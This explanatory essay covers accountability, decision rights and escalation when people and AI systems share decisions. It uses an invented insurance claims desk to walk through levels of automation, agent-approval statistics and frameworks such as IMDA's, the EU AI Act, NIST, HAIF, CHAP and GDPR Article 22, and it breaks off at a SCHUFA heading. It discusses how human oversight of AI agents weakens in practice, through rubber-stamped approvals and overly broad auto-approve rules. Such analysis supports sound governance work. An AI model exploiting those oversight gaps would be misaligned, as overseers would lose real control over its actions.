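# Governing decisions shared by people and AI systems: accountability, arbitration and escalation

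## What it means to share a decision with an AI system

A shared decision is one that an AI system and at least one person both contribute to before it takes effect. For example, software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis, or a coding assistant proposes a command and a programmer allows or blocks it. Insurers, public agencies, banks and transport operators have similar arrangements, and each must decide how much weight to give the software's output, what the person may do about it, and who explains the outcome if it goes wrong.

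Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production had spent decades studying how people supervise automatic equipment before current AI arrived. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to this history and defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Because oversight is deliberate, being near the screen is not enough, and someone has to assign the role and train whoever fills it.

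### A claims desk

A hypothetical home insurer receives 400 claims a day. An AI model processes each claim first and recommends full payment, part payment or refusal. One of the insurer's ten adjusters then decides whether to pay and how much, and hard cases go to a supervisor.

A customer claims €6,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The model recommends refusing the claim because the photographs show staining that usually takes months to form. The adjuster also has a plumber's report that describes a sudden break.

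A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given question, including the authority to reject what the AI system proposes. An insurer might give adjusters the right to decide claims up to €10,000 and reserve larger claims for a supervisor. It might also let payments under €500 go out on the model's recommendation alone, in which case no person decides those claims one by one.

When the adjuster and the model disagree, the insurer may let the adjuster reject the model's recommendation, which is called an override and settles the matter. Alternatively, the insurer could require a second adjuster to agree before anyone departs from the recommendation. In this field, a procedure for settling such disagreements is called arbitration (the term doesn't refer here to private tribunals for contract disputes).

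Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, or reporting it upward afterwards. The case could go to the supervisor because of the sum involved, the model's low confidence, or the disagreement.

If the insurer refuses the claim and the plumber turns out to have been right, who answers for the result? The adjuster confirmed the refusal, but the supervisor never saw it. A software company (the provider) developed the model and put it on the market, and the insurer (the deployer) chose to use it in its own work.

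An organisation can answer one of these questions well and another badly. For example, ten adjusters who handle 400 claims a day have about twelve minutes for each, and their manager may mark them down every time they depart from the model. Each adjuster formally holds the decision right and will answer for a refused claim, but has little practical chance of preventing the refusal. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of oversight, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

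### Where the person stands

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, or watch the system as it runs, able to intervene. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, uses the common names "in the loop" for the first role and "on the loop" for the second. A person can also set rules in advance for what the system may do and when anyone may use it, and then leave individual cases alone.

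At the claims desk, an adjuster in the loop approves every payment and refusal. An adjuster on the loop watches decisions go out and can freeze one that looks wrong. The head of claims writes a rule in advance that lets the model pay any burst-pipe claim under €500 that comes with a plumber's report and sends every other claim to an adjuster.

The terms for human oversight are used loosely. The European Commission, presenting its expert group's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. Datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide for AI developers with definitions modelled on the EU ones, describes the person in command as someone who oversees the system and its implications and can decide when and how to use it. This role is close to setting the rules in advance, though broader. The guide also counts intervention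 during the system's design as part of being on the loop, which RAND's short definition does not mention. A policy that promises "a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless it also specifies what that human does, when, and with what power.

Each of these positions has risks. People who approve one recommendation after another are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. People who monitor a system face a different problem. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." Rules set in advance avoid both problems, but a badly written rule repeats its mistake in every case it covers until someone checks the results across cases.

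That is a reason to combine them, and large organisations mostly do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study many cases and retrain the model or redesign the work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the claims desk, an adjuster could correct the burst-pipe refusal within minutes, but only someone who looked at several months of refusals would notice that the model misclassifies a certain kind of old floor stain as a slow leak.

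### Ten levels of automation, and what one scale leaves out

These positions go back to work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Divers were reaching their depth limits, the water was often too murky for cameras, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone. The practical course was to give the machine short routines and have a person supervise it. Engineers at MIT were then developing an arm that could unscrew a nut by itself, testing by force whether the nut had come free. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick.

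This work produced a list of ten levels, ranging from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set the standard wording, which the table below paraphrases. The right-hand column applies the levels to the invented claim.

| Level | What the computer does | At the claims desk |
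|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The adjuster works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The model lists payment, part payment and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The model strikes out full payment |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The model recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal letter goes out once the adjuster approves |
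| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out in an hour unless the adjuster stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The letter goes out and the adjuster receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The adjuster learns of the letter by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The adjuster receives notice only of cases that the software selects |
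| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Nobody at the desk sees the letter or can stop it |

Up to level 5, nothing happens without the person, who is therefore in the loop. At level 6 the person is on the loop, and this is also true at level 7 if the adjuster can still undo the action. From level 8 upward, people can dependably influence the decision only through rules set beforehand. Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes little engineering, but it matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the adjuster doesn't respond. If the adjuster is off sick, the refusal is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

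The scale has drawn criticism for decades, some of it from its makers. One difficulty is that a system can sit at different levels in different parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The claims desk looks like level 4 if one considers only the choice of action. But if the model also assembles the file and leaves the plumber's report out of its summary, the adjuster has full authority over the decision but makes it without the main evidence.

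Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea of a single line from human control to automation, because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts them on two separate axes instead. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than a bare hand would. An airbag is automated and leaves no time for human control, while a bicycle is controlled by its rider and has little automation. Too much automation or too much human control can cause trouble. His example of too much automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manufacturer left out of the user manual, so pilots had no training in switching to manual override. He says a train driver has too much control when no system limits the train's speed on a curve.

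Shneiderman is right about the trade-off but less convincing when he treats full automation as the hidden goal of the list, since putting it last in a list of possibilities does not necessarily mean recommending it. Many readers did, however, treat the levels as steps toward full automation. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. He also quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found the levels unproductive as a roadmap for development.

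For governance, the scale's largest omission is probably accountability. A level specifies who acts but not who has to answer for the decision. The scale describes one person, one computer and one decision, with no supervisor, second adjuster or customer with a complaint. Level 5 applies equally to an adjuster who rejects recommendations freely and to one who loses a bonus for doing so.

### Answering for the result

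People often use "accountability" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account. An organisation can check only for the mechanism.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens's study of European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body, can question the actor and then judge its conduct. The actor may face consequences, which can be informal and need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone, for example, may still obtain redress by exposing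 a failure that others then punish. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

The definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. If the insurer publishes its model's error rate, it is being transparent, but it is accountable only when a particular forum can ask about the figure and act on the answer. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and incentives that come before the act, with no account of conduct afterwards. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his forum need not be the actor's employer or principal, so the definition applies fairly well to a private insurer facing a court or a regulator.

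Three neighbouring ideas need separating from it, and the burst-pipe claim pulls them apart. Suppose the refusal was wrong.

- The task of assessing the claim belonged to the adjuster. People often call this "responsibility" too, in the sense of a job description, but having a task does not by itself determine who judges the work or what follows from a failure.
- Moral responsibility is a matter of who deserves blame. It usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had some control over it. An adjuster who never received the plumber's report may deserve none.
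- Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate someone or to bear a penalty. The insurer may owe the customer €6,000 under the policy even if nobody at the desk did anything blameworthy.

Someone can be accountable without being blamed or having to pay. The adjuster may have to explain the decision to the supervisor, explain it well, and face neither consequence. English makes these distinctions easier than many languages do. In *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007), Bovens lists French, Spanish, German and Japanese among the languages with no exact equivalent for "accountability", though he observes that Dutch comes close, with *verantwoording* beside *verantwoordelijkheid*.

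In 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a person with a bike, whom the automated driving system had failed to identify. According to RAND, people disputed whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the human safety driver was at fault, and the case ended five years later when the driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge. Whether the driver deserved most of the blame is a separate question. Some writers would see a responsibility gap here, in which it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

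RAND advises that every AI system should have a documented human owner, one person rather than a committee, who is accountable for its performance and failures. This supplies the actor that Bovens requires, but an owner whom nobody questions, or who faces no consequences, does not meet his other requirements. One individual is also not always the right actor. Bovens explains that where many people have contributed to an outcome, a forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, start with whoever is at the top, or judge each person by their own contribution. The burst-pipe customer will want the first of these, because they then don't have to find out who at the desk did what.

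### When the system acts in many small steps

So far the model has produced one recommendation per claim, which a person could weigh. An AI agent plans and takes actions through software tools, as well as producing text or scores. Suppose the insurer replaces its model with an agent that asks the customer for photographs, looks up the policy, books an inspection, classifies the damage, drafts the letter and queues the payment. If the agent takes 30 actions per claim, the desk's 400 daily claims will involve 12,000 actions, or 1,200 per adjuster. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would take about 67 of the 80 hours that the ten adjusters work in a day. At one minute each, it would take 200 hours, far more than the adjusters have.

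Besides the time involved, another problem is that the agent may effectively decide the burst-pipe claim when it files the damage as "gradual", a step that looks like clerical work. By the time the refusal letter comes up for approval, everything in the file already supports it.

Data from software work, where agents spread first, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls by the company's models, which are single requests to run a program, fetch a file or send a message. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step gets less practical as the steps multiply, and Anthropic also suspects that experienced users bring harder tasks and allow more independence. Experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had moved from approving each action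 (in the loop) to supervising and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Newer users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an insurer. The figures come from one company, whose own model did much of the classifying, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, but an insurer's refusal is harder to undo than a deleted file once the customer has received the letter and given up.

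Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. The company was announcing an automated check to replace those prompts, so it had a reason to make manual approval look poor. It also concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve. By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people still seem to exercise more judgement over a plan than over each of the many steps that follow.

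An insurer that uses an agent would therefore do better to choose a few checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval to continue. Classifying the damage and refusing a claim are obvious candidates. Rules set in advance would have to cover the agent's other actions, and these take some care to write. Programmers already use such rules to let Claude Code run chosen commands without asking, and Anthropic found that many had written rules so broad that they allowed nearly any command.

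## How frameworks divide authority between people and AI systems

An insurer that writes rules for an AI agent must decide who may write them, who may set them aside in a particular case, and whether the agent may do things that the person instructing it may not. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published frameworks that bear on these choices. Few are presented as ways to allocate decision rights, but reading them that way is useful for checking whom a framework names, what power that person gets, whether anyone has to comply, and whose view stands when the person and the AI system disagree. Most frameworks are fairly clear on the first two points and vague on the last.

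### Singapore's framework for AI agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is voluntary, and its recommendations are typically worded as things organisations "should consider".

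The guidance has four dimensions. An organisation first assesses the risks of a proposed use and limits what the agent can access. It then makes people accountable by assigning duties and deciding which actions need a person's approval. The third dimension covers technical controls, from testing before release to monitoring afterwards, and the fourth gives users the information and training they need to handle the agent. Organisations are supposed to repeat this process, so if monitoring reveals a fault, they should revisit the original limits.

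IMDA also distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, which the ten-level scale combines. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, a claims agent that plans its own work from start to finish but has no access to the payment system would have a lot of autonomy, but its action-space would not include making payments.

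IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions because they let the insurer keep a decision with its staff without relying on anyone's vigilance. If an agent must not issue payments, removing the payment tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

Duties inside the organisation fall to four groups. Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation procedures. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users must use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report faults.

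At the claims desk the adjusters would be users, and this list gives them duties but no power over a claim. That power comes from a separate recommendation, in which IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. One of its case studies includes both assigned duties and human approval. PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case answers for responsible use and for having oversight in place, a risk team advises on controls, and an in-house group called the AI Factory builds and monitors the software. Subject specialists, rather than the owner, then check each draft and approve or reject it before anyone relies on it.

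As a rule of thumb, a person who delegates work to an agent should not be able to give it more permissions than they hold themselves. An adjuster who may settle claims up to €10,000 could not have an agent settle one for €15,000. Otherwise, anyone could get around their own limits by asking the agent to act. The user's permissions are only an upper limit. IMDA also recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires, which will often be well below what its user has.

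The ceiling is harder to apply when an adjuster and a supervisor share an agent. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that serve several people with different permissions, or that create other agents to do parts of a job. For now, it advises giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording the capacity in which the agent acts. With that record, the insurer's software could apply the €10,000 limit to the adjuster's instructions and a higher limit to the supervisor's.

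Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, enforces limits of this kind in hardware. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access, which contribution rates and expense caps apply, and the most it may transfer in total. A secure processor checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, so a transfer above the limit fails even if nobody notices it. The processor cannot check whether the director set a sensible limit.

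IMDA's framework offers less guidance on disagreements in general. At a checkpoint, the person can approve or reject, and for complicated work they might edit the agent's plan before the agent proceeds. The framework has no procedure for cases where a second employee objects to the rejection. It lists conflicting goals among agents as a risk to watch for.

### Dayos and its three tiers

The framework's clearest example of dividing authority before a system goes live comes from Dayos, an enterprise software company headquartered in Singapore. Dayos replaced its ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal IT request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before making the switch, according to IMDA, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically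 review each step. The scores determined which of three tiers each type of ticket belonged to.

Out of 1,000 tickets, about 600 would fall into the first tier, which covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a fix, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects to it, without involving an engineer. A designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 300 tickets would fall into the second tier, which includes failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts (a company's list of bookkeeping categories). The agent investigates and proposes a fix, but can't act until a qualified engineer approves it. People would handle the last 100 without the agent, including security changes and the release of software into live use.

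People with technical authority decide about 400 of every 1,000 tickets, and they have the agent's diagnosis for 300 of those. The second tier is at level 5 on the ten-level scale because nothing happens until the engineer approves. The first tier resembles level 5 because an employee has to confirm, but that employee is the customer rather than a reviewer. Someone who has asked for access to a folder is not well placed to judge whether they should have it.

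The scheme also depends on the agent sorting tickets correctly. Dayos decided which tier each type of ticket belongs to, but the agent works out what type each incoming ticket is. If it mistook a change of permissions, which belongs in the third tier, for a routine access request, no engineer would see the ticket, and the next audit, which covers only a sample, might be up to two weeks away. Dayos seems too optimistic in holding that errors in the first tier do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. Someone wrongly granted access could read information before the company withdraws that access.

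Dayos reports that it retired the old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Neither figure shows whether the tiers are in the right place. Judging that would require the error rate in each tier and the share of the agent's proposals that engineers reject. The method is still worth copying, because it makes the company decide who has authority over each type of case before anyone is under pressure to close tickets.

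The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, does something similar before deployment. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, and the level determines how demanding a review an agent must pass before anyone can use it. This settles who may approve a deployment, which is a separate right from approving what the agent later does.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly AI systems for listed areas such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). Annex III would usually cover an employer's tool for ranking job applicants, but it includes insurance only for pricing and risk assessment in life and health cover, so the model at the home insurer's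 claims desk probably falls outside it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an employer could not avoid that classification by having a person make the final choice. The draft also treats several linked agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A provider therefore can't escape the rules by splitting the work among agents that each look harmless.

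The current wording of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, puts the first duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a given situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so overseeing a simple scoring tool may require less than overseeing a surgical system.

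The Act's preamble is a little more explicit about control. According to *Recital 73*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system responds to its human operator and cannot override its built-in limits. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.

Article 26 covers the deployer's half of the job, which requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Each half depends on the other, since an override button is of little use if the employer penalizes people for using it.

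When the reviewer and the system disagree, Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the reviewer override the system, but it doesn't make the reviewer's decision final within the organisation. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could presumably let a senior doctor reverse a junior doctor's override. A rule that the assigned reviewer always needs someone else's consent to override the system would be harder to defend, because the reviewer would then seem to lack the authority that Article 26 requires. The Act doesn't say exactly how far a deployer can limit the reviewer's power to override.

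The EU AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If one reviewer confirms the match and the other doesn't, the deployer must not act, so this arbitration rule resolves disagreement in favour of inaction. However, the rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and the software is especially likely to be used in these areas.

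McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the human overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. She is right about the overseer, since Article 26 describes the person's qualities but gives no job title or rank. She claims that many companies give the role to senior staff they had let go and then rehired as contractors, and such contractors may be reluctant to overrule anything. Her complaint about enforcement is overstated, because the Act has chapters on market surveillance and penalties, but a regulator may find it hard to prove that a reviewer had authority only on paper.

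None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley says that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL lists both these dates and the original deadlines of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and it includes human oversight among the postponed obligations. Other laws still apply, including rules that depend on whether a person really took part in a decision.

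### The NIST and ISO standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for organisations to define and distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for someone to be responsible for switching off a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use. The organisation chooses these people and decides how much power they have over individual cases.

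In early 2026, NIST asked for public comment on the security of AI agents and announced an initiative on agent standards. This work began with security, identity and the ability of different companies' agents to work together. Identity matters for decision rights because nobody can enforce a limit on the permissions delegated to an agent without knowing which person it is acting for. Identity standards alone would still fall far short of a rule on who decides.

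ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to run its AI. Top management must assign the relevant responsibilities and authorities and tell staff what they are. The standard also includes a control for dividing responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify an organisation against the standard, and a customer can demand the certificate in a contract. The burst-pipe customer would know from a certificate that the insurer has a documented way of assigning authority, but not whether the adjuster could overrule the model.

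Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, objects that NIST's framework and the AI Act set constraints without describing how people will work within them. They call for oversight but don't specify who should perform it, what criteria that person should use or how to handle exceptions. Bara is proposing a framework of his own, but his objection is fair about decision rights. A general standard could require each organisation to record who makes the final decision when a reviewer and an AI system disagree, even though it could hardly name the right person in every hospital, bank and software team. Neither NIST nor ISO explicitly includes this requirement.

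### Answering for the whole system, or checking each decision

In finance, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person in each loop. This is a view and not a rule, but the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already makes particular senior managers in financial firms accountable for particular areas of the business.

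The officials have a good case. The executive who answers for a system can change its thresholds, hire more reviewers or switch it off, while an adjuster with twelve minutes per claim can do none of these. Continuous human oversight of every agent workflow also becomes impractical at scale, as IMDA accepts. And if an executive answers for the overall result, the firm can't as easily blame the last employee who clicked "approve".

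But this kind of accountability works mostly afterwards and in aggregate. The head of claims might meet every target for accurate refusals and still have wrongly refused the burst-pipe claim, leaving the customer with a ruined kitchen. An adjuster who has the plumber's report can catch that error before the refusal letter goes out. Similarly, a customer whose bank account is frozen by mistake may be unable to pay this month's rent, even if the bank apologizes next month.

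Individual review also continues in banking. One of IMDA's case studies covers the private-banking arm of OCBC, a Singapore bank, which uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth comes from. The agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept the customer. Designated staff validate and approve each memo.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and officials, proposes delegating more to agents when a qualified person can easily inspect the output, someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and the stakes are limited. It recommends stronger human authority where the evidence is ambiguous or the consequences are large. The paper also argues that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence,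 time, information and authority to challenge the system. If an insurer cannot supply these, individual review will achieve little, and the officials' scepticism is justified.

Reviewers may also lose competence even if the procedure stays the same. Wu and colleagues point out that the high-volume, easily checked tasks that suit agents best are the ones through which junior staff learn to judge harder cases. If an insurer hands all its simple claims to an agent, it might therefore have reviewers some years later who have never assessed a claim themselves. Wu and colleagues criticise existing frameworks for assuming that reviewers will keep the ability to use sign-offs and audit trails.

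The two approaches can work together, since an accountable executive can require individual review wherever an error would be serious and hard to undo. The executive's accountability is a poor substitute for review in those cases, because the customer needs a correct decision more than someone to hold responsible for an error.

### HAIF, a method for teams

Bara's Human-AI Integration Framework (HAIF) is an attempt to fit these choices into a team's weekly routine. Before any delegated task begins, the team names a human owner who accepts accountability for the output. Bara does not allow a "process" to be accountable instead, because then no individual would have enough reason to maintain the standard of checking. The owner doesn't have to inspect everything, and for highly automated work may only verify that the monitoring worked. HAIF is close to the financial officials' position in this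 respect, but it places accountability lower in the organisation.

The team rates each type of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has done at such tasks before. It then uses a matrix to turn the ratings into a tier.

- In Tier 1 a person does the work with help from the AI system.
- In Tier 2 the system produces the output and a person reviews it before delivery.
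- In Tier 3 people review a sample, initially 20%, and automated checks cover the rest.
- In Tier 4 the system works alone within set limits, subject to periodic audits.

A separate label, "AI-restricted", marks work that people must do themselves.

Suppose the claims team rates burst-pipe claims as medium for both definition and verifiability, and the model's record as "established". If an error would have medium consequences, the matrix gives Tier 2, in which an adjuster reviews every recommendation. If the team considers the consequences high, perhaps because wrongful refusals lead to lawsuits, the matrix gives Tier 1. If the model's record were only "emerging", the model would not be allowed to handle a high-consequence task.

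Bara makes it much easier to reduce the AI system's authority than to increase it. A task needs at least three cycles of acceptable results to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and another eight to reach Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without formal approval. Even the newest adjuster could therefore take a whole class of claims away from the model, and none of the official frameworks grants that right. For a disagreement over a single claim, HAIF relies on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who can't verify the output must escalate it or learn how to verify it.

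No field evidence supports HAIF. Bara demonstrates it on an invented software team of six and describes his thresholds as estimates that need calibration. Even this example shows how teams might apply the matrix loosely. The team puts a documentation task in Tier 2, although the nearest row, with medium verifiability and an emerging record, would put it in Tier 1. The documentation then needs significant revision, and the team moves the task to Tier 1 for the next cycle.

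### CHAP, a protocol for review and override

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is more technical. It proposes a common format for the messages that people, agents and other software exchange when they share a piece of work. At present, a reviewer's correction might end up in a chat thread at one company and a ticket comment at another, which makes it hard to find out later who changed what. The protocol is still a draft (version 0.2), and its authors work at Brightbeam AI.

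A service called the coordinator receives each message, checks that the organisation's policy authorises the sender to send it, and records it if so. When an agent finishes a draft, the coordinator can request a review from a person. The reviewer may approve the draft, reject it, override it with a changed version, abstain or escalate. Abstaining is an explicit act, which distinguishes a reviewer who thinks they shouldn't decide from one who hasn't responded.

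An override message carries the original, the changes, the result and the reviewer's reason. It can also indicate whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision, which distinguishes an adjuster who rewrites a refusal letter in a kinder tone from one who turns the refusal into a payment. An insurer that counted these overrides separately could tell whether its model words letters badly or decides claims badly, problems that need different fixes.

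Shahid and colleagues define a handoff for shift changes. The departing employee proposes a transfer and summarizes each open task, its next action and anything blocking it. Once the incoming employee accepts, the coordinator reassigns the work. This closes an easily overlooked gap in decision rights, where two people each believe the other is responsible for the case.

When several people review a decision, the organisation can choose among voting rules, including approval by any one person, approval by all, a quorum, and weighted votes with or without a veto. In one example, a proposed goodwill credit exceeds what a single reviewer may authorise. The rule requires yes votes with a total weight of 2, so if each reviewer's vote has a weight of 1, two reviewers must approve the credit before a separate agent issues it.

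In another example, a claimant tells a motor insurer by phone that they were driving to their mother's funeral when the collision happened. The insurer's agent marks the claimant as potentially vulnerable, which sends the file to a senior handler within four hours, whatever the size of the claim. The handler corrects the agent's error about which damage predated the accident and applies the firm's policy on vulnerable customers. The handler's authority to overrule the agent comes from the insurer's policy, while CHAP provides a way to route the case and record the override.

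The protocol can accommodate almost any rule on who prevails but doesn't choose one. The operator sets the thresholds, decision criteria and depth of review. CHAP also can't detect when a person approves a draft without reading it, a problem that Shahid and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope. Two versions of the software, in different programming languages, pass the same technical tests, so the message format seems to work, but it is unknown whether the protocol leads to better decisions. Shahid and colleagues list pilots and comparative studies as future work, and they warn that badly designed review steps could overburden reviewers or encourage mechanical approval.

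### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Who holds authority | What that person can do | Binding? | Who prevails in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Decision makers, product and security teams, and users, each with their own duties | Approve, reject or edit at chosen checkpoints | No | The person at the checkpoint; no rule for disputes between people |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people whom the deployer assigns | Monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The reviewer can override; remote biometric matches generally need two people to confirm |
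| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Executives, and overseers whom the organisation chooses | Oversee the system and switch it off | No | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | People whom top management assigns | Whatever the organisation specifies | Only through a contract | The organisation decides |
| Financial officials' view, as Alexander reports it | Whoever answers for the system overall | Left open | No | Left open |
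| Bara's HAIF | A named owner for each output | Review the output; any team member can demote the AI system | No | The reviewer, where a person reviews the output |
| CHAP, from Shahid and colleagues | People and agents whom the operator authorises | Approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate | No | The reviewer, or a vote under a rule that the operator chooses |

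## When the law counts a person as the decision-maker

The AI Act's oversight duties won't apply before December 2027, but since 2018 EU data protection law has treated decisions differently depending on whether a person really took part in them. The UK and California now have their own tests. All three are meant to distinguish a person who decides from one who only signs. If the person only signs, the law treats the decision as automated, and the organisation must give the customer extra rights or, in some cases, stop making decisions that way.

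### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

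Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision can still count as "solely" automated even if an employee clicks a button at the end. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Rijo explains that a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not take the decision outside Article 22.

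An organisation may make a solely automated decision of this kind only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

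Refusing the burst-pipe claim would probably count as a legal effect, because it determines whether the customer receives €6,000 under the policy. The insurer would therefore want to show that an adjuster made the decision. It could also argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but having ten adjusters who could do the work weakens that argument.

### SCHUFA and the score that was a decision

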